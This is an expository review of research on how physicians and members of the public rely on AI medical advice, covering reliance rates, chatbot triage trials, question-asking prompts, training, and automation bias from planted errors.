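Both rates can be high only if the person has some way of telling good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person might learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no recognisable pattern. If all of the AI's errors were random, the person would do best to follow its advice always or never, depending on whether the AI or the person was more accurate on average.

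Not all researchers use this pair of rates. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found no agreed measure of appropriate reliance. Some of the studies only counted how often people followed right and wrong advice. Novices took part in 20 of the 22, so evidence from professionals is scarce.

### The four cells in an experiment with physicians

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physician first answered alone, then saw the answer chosen by a system called CORA and the passages it cited. CORA searches guidelines and a textbook and passes what it finds to a language model, here Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The physician judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

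Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after the physicians saw the AI's advice. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed level and 1 declined. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When a physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%), a rate called relative AI reliance (RAIR). When the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%), a rate called relative self-reliance (RSR).

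Chanda and colleagues do not report the four cells directly, but their counts are enough to calculate them. The physicians were right at first in 521 cases, of which 498 stayed right and 23 became wrong. CORA was wrong in 48 of those 521, so both were right in 473. The physicians were wrong at first in 215 cases. CORA was right in 171 of those, so both were wrong in 44.

| First answer | CORA right | CORA wrong |
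|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong | 171 | 44 |

By this calculation, CORA alone was right in 473 + 171 = 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. That is close to the 86.4% that Chanda and colleagues report for the larger pool of questions from which they drew the sample. The physicians with CORA were right in 608 cases. They did much better than they had alone, but they would have been right in 36 more cases if they had always copied CORA's answer.

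The formula predicts 473 + 110 + 31 = 614 right answers, six more than the physicians gave, because it assumes that nobody abandons a right answer that the AI also gave. Physicians abandoned 23 right answers. CORA was wrong in 17 of those cases, but in the other six it had given the same right answer as the physician, who still switched to a wrong one. The published counts do not explain why. An unconvincing citation may have made physicians doubt a right answer, or some may have misclicked.

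The cells also show where the missing accuracy was. Each row below changes one or both rates and leaves everything else as observed.

| Reliance | Right answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | 608 | 82.6% |
| Perfect RSR | 625 | 84.9% |
| Perfect RAIR | 669 | 90.9% |
| Both perfect | 686 | 93.2% |

If the physicians had rejected all the wrong advice, the pairs would have gained 17 right answers and still scored below CORA alone. Accepting all the right advice would have added 61. The physicians made the two errors at almost the same rate, but they had far more opportunities to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one. Under-reliance therefore reduced accuracy more in this experiment, even though the paper's title warns of false reliance.

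That ranking depends on counting every error equally, but a wrong switch that leads to a missed melanoma may do more harm than several missed corrections. It also depends on how strong the AI is. On the larger benchmark, the same search system built around GPT-5 was right 93.0% of the time. A stronger model is wrong less often, so a physician has fewer chances to prevent an error by rejecting its advice, and each rejection is more likely to be a mistake.

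Some of the gain of nearly 12 percentage points may have come from reconsidering the question rather than from CORA, because every physician answered unaided first and with CORA second. No comparison group took a second look without the AI or with a textbook. Chanda and colleagues also chose only questions for which the search had found enough relevant material, which were 45.5% of the benchmark. A clinic's questions would include many for which the search would not find enough.

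### Citations that seemed to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues then divided the disagreements according to whether the physician had judged at least one cited passage to support CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

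When physicians thought a citation supported an answer, they accepted right answers more than twice as often, but they were also much less likely to reject wrong ones. They gave up 17 right answers when CORA was wrong, and in 15 of those cases they thought a citation supported CORA's answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a cited passage can be about the right disease or drug but lack the fact that settles the question, and that physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing.

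It was reasonable for the physicians to pay attention to the citations, because apparent support was a useful, though far from certain, clue to whether CORA was right. The table implies that CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements with apparent support (84%) and in 50 of the 75 without it (67%).

An RSR of 92% is also less impressive than it looks. In the cases without apparent support, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases when they were right, but they also rejected CORA's answer in 33 of the 50 cases when CORA was right. They ended with 40 right answers out of 75, while copying CORA would have given them 50. With apparent support, they moved away from their own answer in 77% of cases when CORA was right and 65% when it was wrong, a difference of only 12 points. Judging a citation supportive was therefore associated with being more willing to switch in general, much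 more than with knowing better when to switch.

The RSR comparison rests on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals run from 17.2% to 52.6% with apparent support and from 79.2% to 100% without it. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the size of that difference is very uncertain.

The cause is even less clear, because nobody assigned good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those whose minds the answer had already changed may have rated the passages more favourably. Questions on which CORA made plausible mistakes may also have been harder in ways that affected both the rating and the final decision. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately, and include answers with no citations.

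Research on explanations lends some support to the idea that material shown beside an AI's answer can make people's reliance on it better or worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to right advice (RAIR) than those who saw only the features behind the advice. But they were less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong (RSR) than those who saw no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, and the reduction in RSR could be anywhere from 1.0% to 24.6%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and there was no sign that the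 explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

### Feedback and the chance to learn

The physicians who used CORA never found out whether an answer had been right, so they could not learn when to trust its citations. Participants in most studies of human–AI pairs get no such feedback either. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first released December 2025) re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along.

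Berger and colleagues argue that the meta-analysis therefore underestimates what pairs can achieve. The average g against the better member was 0.12 when participants received feedback and −0.17 when they did not. Both 95% intervals include zero, as does the interval for the difference between the two averages (−0.01 to 0.69), so this is only weak evidence for their argument.

The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its advice. Explanations were associated with a clear loss when people got no feedback (−0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11) and an apparent gain when they did (0.30, though the interval of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero). Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can check them against outcomes. That would fit the physicians' experience, since they could read CORA's evidence but couldn't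 find out how often evidence that looked good came with a wrong answer.

The data do not fully support this conclusion. None of the experiments assigned some participants to receive feedback and others to go without, so the comparison is between studies that also differed in their tasks, people and AI systems. Only 24 effect sizes involve both explanations and feedback. The direction of the results did not change when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each feature recorded in the original meta-analysis, but other differences between the studies could still explain the results.

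Some more direct evidence comes from three studies in which Berger and colleagues could follow participants from one case to the next. Participants came to agree more with a better-performing AI as they gained experience, provided that the task gave them informative signals. Most studies report only an average over all cases, which would understate the benefit of feedback because it includes the mistakes people made before they had learned from it.

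Feedback would probably help less in a clinic than in a laboratory. Participants in these experiments usually saw the right answer after every case. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn poorly from late or unreliable feedback, and a physician may wait months to discover that a diagnosis was wrong, or never find out because the patient went elsewhere. A hospital could give staff prompt feedback by having them practise on old cases with known outcomes, including cases in which the AI gave a wrong answer with a convincing citation. A randomised experiment could test whether this raises RSR without lowering RAIR.

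## Members of the public using a medical chatbot

Most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom lack the training a physician would use to check its answer, and they also have to work out which details to mention. The British trial by Bean and colleagues measured how well they manage.

### The British trial

Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, in groups that reflected the national population. Each person worked through up to two of ten medical scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers) or to a control group told to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used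 a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

Participants chose which of five services the patient needed, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. A response counted as correct if it named any of these conditions.

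| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The realistic alternative to a chatbot is a search engine, so the control group is the more useful comparison for someone deciding whether to use a chatbot. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, their odds were 1 to 2. Odds 1.76 times as high mean that about 47% of the control group named one, roughly 14 percentage points more than the chatbot users.

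The groups did not differ detectably in how well they chose a service. About 43% of all responses were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The models alone outscored their users by about 60 percentage points at identifying conditions but by only about 12 at choosing the service, and with Llama 3 the second gap could have been due to chance. The choice of service affects a patient's safety more directly, so the widely quoted fall from 95% to 35% in identified conditions exaggerates the practical loss. The scoring of conditions also rewarded long lists, because one match was enough, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The models alone chose the wrong service in 44% of cases, so a user who described everything perfectly and followed the advice would still often have gone to the wrong place.

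People who used GPT-4o were nevertheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes. They had done no better at choosing a service and worse at naming conditions, so their satisfaction was a poor guide to whether the chatbot had helped.

### Where the information was lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations. The average was about 69%, roughly 26 percentage points lower than when the models received the whole scenario. Users' final answers included a relevant condition even less often, by at least another 34 points.

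Bean and colleagues closely read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found some of what went wrong. Sixteen of the conversations opened with incomplete information. In nine of those, users never added symptoms, while in the other seven they did so later, sometimes because the model asked. One person with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. Several users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

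The models made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, they began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, they focused on a single term that had little to do with the problem, in one case "Saudi Arabia". In another conversation, a model recommended that a user in Britain call an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

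GPT-4o gave opposite advice to two people with the brain-bleed scenario, although both reported a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the person it told to seek emergency care wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", while the other described a "terrible headache".

Bean and colleagues present the pair as an example of inconsistent replies to similar messages. But only one message described the headache as sudden, an important sign of a bleed, so the different replies may reflect a real medical difference. The advice to rest would still be unjustified, because the doctors' list for this scenario also included meningitis and the reply could have included a question about how the headache began. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that nobody knows why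 the replies differed so much. Sending both messages many times, with and without the word "suddenly", would show how much of the difference was due to that word and how much to chance.

The second loss is partly explained by how barely users could tell the models' good suggestions from the bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were on the lists, compared with the roughly 34% expected if users had picked at random from the models' suggestions. A GP who co-wrote the study adds, in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, that participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis.

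The trial cannot show how much of this loss came from under-reliance and how much from users overlooking a suggestion. It also did not record what people thought before they used the chatbot, so it gives no figure for relative AI reliance.

### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict the results

Developers usually test a medical model on exam questions or on conversations in which a second model simulates the patient. Bean and colleagues tried both methods on the same ten scenarios.

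The exam consisted of 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. MedQA is a collection based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed. Their exam scores were higher than their users' scores in 56 of 60 comparisons, and the two sets of scores were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions relevant to a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

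An exam question skips both steps where information was lost. Its writer has already chosen the relevant facts and put them in medical language, so the model doesn't need to ask for more, and nobody has to understand the reply. Noise may also partly explain the weak relationship, because a few scenarios had very few matching questions (six for tinnitus, ten for the brain bleed).

Simulated patients should approximate real users better, since they hold a conversation. The researchers gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and had it consult each of the three models ten times. These patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right service in 57.3%, both well above the real participants' rates. The models scored far higher than 60.7% when they read the scenario directly, so some of the loss seems to come from conversation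 itself, even when no human takes part.

The simulation also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients did 10 points better at choosing a service, real people using the same model did only 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real performance. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients either always or never chose the right service, whereas real people varied.

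One likely reason is that a simulated patient has the complete scenario and never skims or forgets it. A model told to have no medical knowledge also still has that knowledge, so it may mention the details that matter. The problem occurs outside medicine too. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes an experiment that compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration, which inflated the success rates of the systems tested.

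### Whether newer models would do better

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are old models. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that OpenAI responded to the trial by saying it had phased out the version tested and that its current models are significantly better at health questions. The company cited internal data on the models' mistakes, but those data do not show what users do with better answers.

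The trial suggests where better models could help. The older models it tested, when working alone, had little room to improve at naming conditions but much more at choosing a service. A newer model might also reduce the losses in conversation by asking better questions or making fewer wrong suggestions.

The GP writing in Business Standard argues that triage studies of newer systems have found the same problems. But tests such as the disputed ChatGPT Health study had no human users, so they cannot show whether people now get more out of a conversation. A study led by Penn State, due for presentation in June 2026, came closer by using everyday health questions from general users, and found that the chatbots' answers were nearly 76% accurate. It measured the answers, which the British trial found to be the smaller part of the problem.

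Few studies examine what people do after using a medical chatbot. A 2026 review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found ten studies of chatbots for assessing symptoms and managing self-care. On symptoms, the evidence about whether people follow a chatbot's advice or seek care came largely from their stated intentions. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that looked at both patients' intentions and the care they actually sought. The platform they used, which was built for assessing symptoms, reduced their uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care, but the result may not hold for a general chatbot.

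The most realistic recent test involved AMIE, Google's conversational system for taking medical histories and suggesting diagnoses. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), it interviewed patients with urgent concerns before they visited a primary care clinic. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, the 98 patients used it up to five days ahead, and in more than half of cases its suggestions included the diagnosis that doctors eventually confirmed.

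Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for any of the safety reasons set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. Every patient already had an appointment, so nobody had to rely on the chatbot to decide whether to seek care.

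None of these studies settles whether people make better medical decisions with a 2026 chatbot than without one. Answering that would require repeating the British trial with current models. The control group would need current tools too, because AI summaries in search results, which were still uncommon in 2024, have made searching more like asking a chatbot.

### Asking questions before giving advice

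Doctors do not expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask questions. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis in 66 cases. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, cite this result in proposing that a chatbot should interview patients before advising them.

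They tested the idea in July 2026 on three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Physicians wrote four cases that opened with vague, misspelled messages and revealed the danger later. In one, the patient begins by blaming food poisoning for their vomiting, and only afterwards mentions a "sugar problem" and a skipped injection, which point to diabetic ketoacidosis. Each model handled each case once with no special instruction and once with an instruction to do four things:

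- ask the few questions most likely to change how urgent the problem is
- tell the patient plainly if something they plan to do is unsafe
- recommend the right level of care, without sending everyone to the emergency department
- write a short summary that the patient can read to a clinician

The first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question in 9 of 12 conversations without the instruction and in none with it. The exception was a case that opened with chest pain, where all three uninstructed models began with warnings and questions. The danger of advising too early was therefore greatest when the complaint sounded harmless. In another case, a 60-year-old man with stomach pain said he was going "to drink and sleep". The uninstructed OpenAI model took "drink" to mean water and recommended small sips, while the same model with the instruction advised him against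 alcohol.

Models that asked questions first did not always ask the right ones. The scripted patients revealed the key facts whatever the model did, so Hua and colleagues also ran two cases with a simulated patient who disclosed medical facts only when asked. In the vomiting case, diabetes came up before the patient's scripted mention of skipped insulin in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. In the other case, about a swollen calf, every model uncovered the long car ride that raised the risk of a blood clot.

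The experiment is too small to estimate how often any of this happens. It also does not show whether the instruction made patients safer, because the models' final advice was usually cautious even without it. Once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, every model identified the danger. The instruction would help most with patients who stop reading after the first reply, but the experiment included no real patients.

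A patient's own guess is another reason to ask questions first, because a suggestion can lead a model to a wrong answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) took 100 exam questions and added a line to each that named a wrong option as the correct answer. Three models scored 87% to 91% without the line and 13% to 26% with it. A patient who says "maybe food poisoning" gives a much weaker hint, so the effect is probably smaller.

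People seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions before it answers theirs. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google in which 163 people asked about their own health. In the first, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked several questions before answering over one that answered at once. In the last, 130 people tried both an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, which asked no questions in 90% of its first replies, and a version trained to seek details. They found the版 version that sought details more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference for which to use on a future topic.

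The chatbot's questions have to be easy to see. In the second study, the chatbot scattered its questions through long replies, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. One participant thought they were rhetorical. Sayres and colleagues later moved the answer to a separate column and left the questions in the main conversation, and many more people responded. They changed the layout and the model together, so it is unclear how much, if at all, each change contributed to the improvement.

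Satisfaction is again weak evidence of accuracy, which Sayres and colleagues did not measure. They also cite earlier work in which models performed worse when told to ask clarifying questions. But in *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), a system that interviewed simulated patients for about 12 exchanges correctly diagnosed 91.3% of 254 invented cases, compared with 86.6% for GPT-5, which usually answered straight after the opening message. The interviewing system's developer built the test, and the two systems differed in more than how they questioned patients.

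### How laypeople and physicians judge the same answers

Even after a perfect interview, the user still has to judge the reply, and Afolabi and colleagues found signs that laypeople notice different things in an answer than physicians do. They took 30 questions from a public medical forum and collected one answer to each question from each of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

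| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Clear steps to take (laypeople) | Ease of understanding (laypeople) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 4.36 | 3.83 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.87 | 4.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 3.65 | 4.20 |

The physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT-5 and rated its answers the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople rated all three models favourably and trusted them about equally. Their trust averaged 3.98 for ChatGPT-5 and 3.91 for Claude, a difference well within the margin of error, although the physicians saw a clear difference in accuracy between the two. A layperson choosing by trust would therefore have had little reason to pick the more accurate model.

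Trust was the main measure on which lay ratings differed little between models, although Afolabi and colleagues describe the lay ratings in general that way. When laypeople rated whether an answer gave clear steps to take, they ranked the models in the same order as physicians did on accuracy, with a wider spread. They ranked the models in the opposite order on ease of understanding. Among ChatGPT-5's answers, those that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. A fuller answer may therefore be medically better but leave its reader understanding less.

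The result fits the idea that expertise changes how people judge an answer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because the two groups answered different questions. Nobody asked the laypeople to rate accuracy or the physicians to rate trust. There were also few laypeople, and their average age was about 25. A better experiment would ask both groups the same questions and include answers with known errors, to see which errors each group catches.

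## What expertise and training change for professionals

Knowing the subject helps professionals check an AI system's answers, and knowing the tool helps them ask good questions and anticipate mistakes. A radiologist with 20 years of practice may never have used a chatbot, while a new graduate may use one every day. A hospital can teach staff to use a tool in a few days but cannot give them 20 years of practice, so it matters how much that training helps.

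### Three trials with physicians

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and the other half had only the usual resources. The physicians received no training in using the model, and 14 of them had used it at most once before.

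For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group had written them. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The adjusted difference between the two groups of physicians was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a large gain from GPT-4 is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

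Goh and colleagues refined the prompt for GPT-4's solo runs over several rounds, while the physicians wrote their own. Prompting skill may therefore explain part of the gap between GPT-4's 92% alone and the physicians' 76% with its help. They suggest training clinicians in prompting or building a tested prompt into the software. Physicians who already used the model more than once a month scored 5 points higher with it, and the others scored half a point lower. The intervals (−7 to 16 and −8 to 7) are too wide to show that familiarity helped.

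Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at LUMS, a university in Lahore, then led two trials with physicians in Pakistan who had trained in AI. According to LUMS, all of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to recognise when the AI is wrong. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), 58 of 60 physicians completed the study. Those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources.

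GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. But the physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases, which Qazi attributes to red flags and contextual factors that the model seems to have missed.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025, later published in *NEJM AI*) tested how errors in a language model's advice affect physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician received six cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These physicians scored 73.3%, while those with error-free advice scored 84.9%.

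| | United States, 2023 | Pakistan, 2024–25 | Pakistan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 50 | 60 (58 finished) | 44 |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Training in AI | None | 20 hours for everyone | 20 hours for everyone |
| Groups compared | With and without the model | With and without the model | Planted errors and error-free advice |
| Scores | 76% and 74% (medians) | 71.4% and 42.6% (means) | 73.3% and 84.9% (means) |
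| Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) | 2 (−4 to 8) | 27.5 (22.8 to 32.2) | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |

The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, three of which had planted errors in the advice. If the errors lowered scores only on those three, the loss there was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only them, their loss on the flawed cases was about 40 points. These are rough estimates, but the 14-point figure probably understates the harm of reading a wrong recommendation.

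### How much of the gain came from training

Drawing on earlier research, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) suggests that the benefits of AI support may be stronger when it comes with AI-literacy training. This is a more cautious claim than saying that training increased the gain from 2 points to 27.5 points.

Physicians with a model scored about the same in the United States (76%) and Pakistan (71.4%). The gain was larger in Pakistan mainly because physicians without the model scored 42.6% there, compared with 74% in the United States. People who miss more diagnoses on their own have more to gain from a good model, whether or not they take a course. Students also gained a lot from a low starting point in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, where they put the correct diagnosis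 first 32.4% of the time without ChatGPT-4o and 77.5% with it.

Training may still have helped. The Pakistani physicians gained 27.5 of the 39 points between their score without the model and the model's own score (about 70%), while the Americans gained 2 of 18 (about 11%). Trained physicians may have written better prompts or recognised good advice more often. But they also had a newer model, and physicians who find the cases hard may defer to it more. The cases and the time limit could matter too.

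To isolate the effect of training, researchers would need four groups, with and without training and with and without the model:

effect of training on the benefit = (trained with AI − trained without AI) − (untrained with AI − untrained without AI)

The Pakistani trial measured the effect of AI access on physicians trained to use AI, and the American trial measured it on physicians without that training. The two effects differ by 25.5 points, but that figure also includes the effects of every other difference between the trials. The Pakistani trial required all participants to be trained, according to its registry entry, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, so it had no untrained group. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned physicians to AI training.

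### Subject knowledge and wrong advice

The trial with planted errors also lacked a group without AI. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes two groups, both of which received AI advice. The results therefore can't show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. In Qazi's earlier trial, trained physicians without AI scored 42.6%, below the 73.3% scored with the flawed advice. But the two trials had different participants, and their cases may have differed in difficulty, so comparing these scores doesn't settle the question either.

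McKnight's Senior Living describes an experiment that measured clinicians' accuracy on three diagnoses with and without AI. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. It rose by 2.9 points when they saw a standard AI model's predictions and fell by 11.3 points when they saw a systematically biased model's predictions. On these figures, a system that behaved like the standard model in four cases out of five and like the biased one in the fifth would bring almost no net benefit.

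Subject knowledge gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
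|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a test with only correct suggestions would have missed most of the value of experience. Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The supposed product was an image reader, and radiologists might respond differently to a language model that produces arguments for its answer.

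*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Specialists working outside their own field may therefore lose some of the protection that experience usually gives.

### Whether a colleague's wrong advice does the same harm

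Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong advice from a human colleague does similar harm. Neither the trial with planted errors nor the mammogram experiment can test this, because nobody in either study received the same errors from a colleague. A direct test would give physicians identical wrong advice, tell a random half that it came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI, and compare their diagnoses.

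The objection is a good reason to be careful with the term "automation bias". The experiments show that wrong advice misleads physicians, but not that physicians check a machine less carefully than they would check a person. They may sometimes be more critical of the machine. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports, in its survey of earlier research, that experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

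Even if a wrong recommendation does equal harm whether it comes from a colleague or from software, the total harm also depends on how often each is wrong and how many decisions each reaches. A physician usually asks a colleague about selected cases, while software can check every visit. AI Consult made more than 8,000 model calls a day during the study by Korom and colleagues at Penda Health, a Nairobi clinic chain. In the later trial by Agweyu and colleagues, experts rated the advice in 42 of 1,000 serious alerts as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A fault in a shared model can also produce the same mistake in every clinic at once.

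The comparison with colleagues can also favour AI, because the realistic alternative to a fallible model may be no second opinion. Agweyu et al. note that primary care staff in such settings often make complex decisions without access to a senior colleague.

### What people take from a course

Studies outside medicine suggest that courses teach routines more easily than scepticism. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined chatbots built by 87 university educators who took an online course on AI. The course covered prompting, the limitations of AI and how to evaluate output. The educators readily used the parts of prompts that came as templates, but rarely used the strategies that did not. They tested their bots on routine questions, but their tests missed 74% of the adversarial ways people later used the bots.

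In an experiment described in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training scored higher on AI literacy than a control group, with the largest gain in understanding data (5.51 compared with 4.41). But they scored about the same as the control group on recognising persuasion by AI (5.53 compared with 5.42). Knowing more about how a model works apparently did not make people much better at noticing its influence.

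Neither study involved clinical decisions, but both suggest that a hospital should test what its course changes. It would do better to give staff cases with planted errors before and after the course, and compare their progress with that of untrained colleagues, than to quiz them on how language models work, which would not show whether they catch a wrong dose. Qazi's team has since looked beyond training, testing warning signals with AI-trained physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026).

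### When an AI declines to advise

Experts can also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether people who consider themselves experts accept more advice when an AI sometimes gives none. In their experiment, 455 online participants made eight decisions about personal finance. They chose an answer, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer.

In one group, the AI advised on every decision. In the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions. The researchers told that group the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but they had chosen the two decisions at random. All the advice in both groups was sound.

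Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to the AI's recommendation. They defined experts as the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes gave no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other participants | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of withholding advice differed significantly between experts and other participants, though the fall among the others could be due to chance. Participants' belief in their own skill predicted how they responded to the missing advice, but how often they chose well without help did not.

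Withholding some advice seems to have stopped experts from losing interest in the rest. The AI sometimes withheld advice from one group and always advised the other. When experts started with a poor answer, the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before the AI first withheld any (60.6% and 56.7%). Afterwards, acceptance was 67.2% in the group with gaps and 41.4% in the group that always received advice.

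Wolczynski and colleagues explain the increase in acceptance by arguing that confident people find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgment. Experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes gave no advice (an average of 2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). But the researchers estimate that the lower effort explained only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase. Participants also rated their effort after finishing the tasks, so the ratings cannot establish what caused the change.

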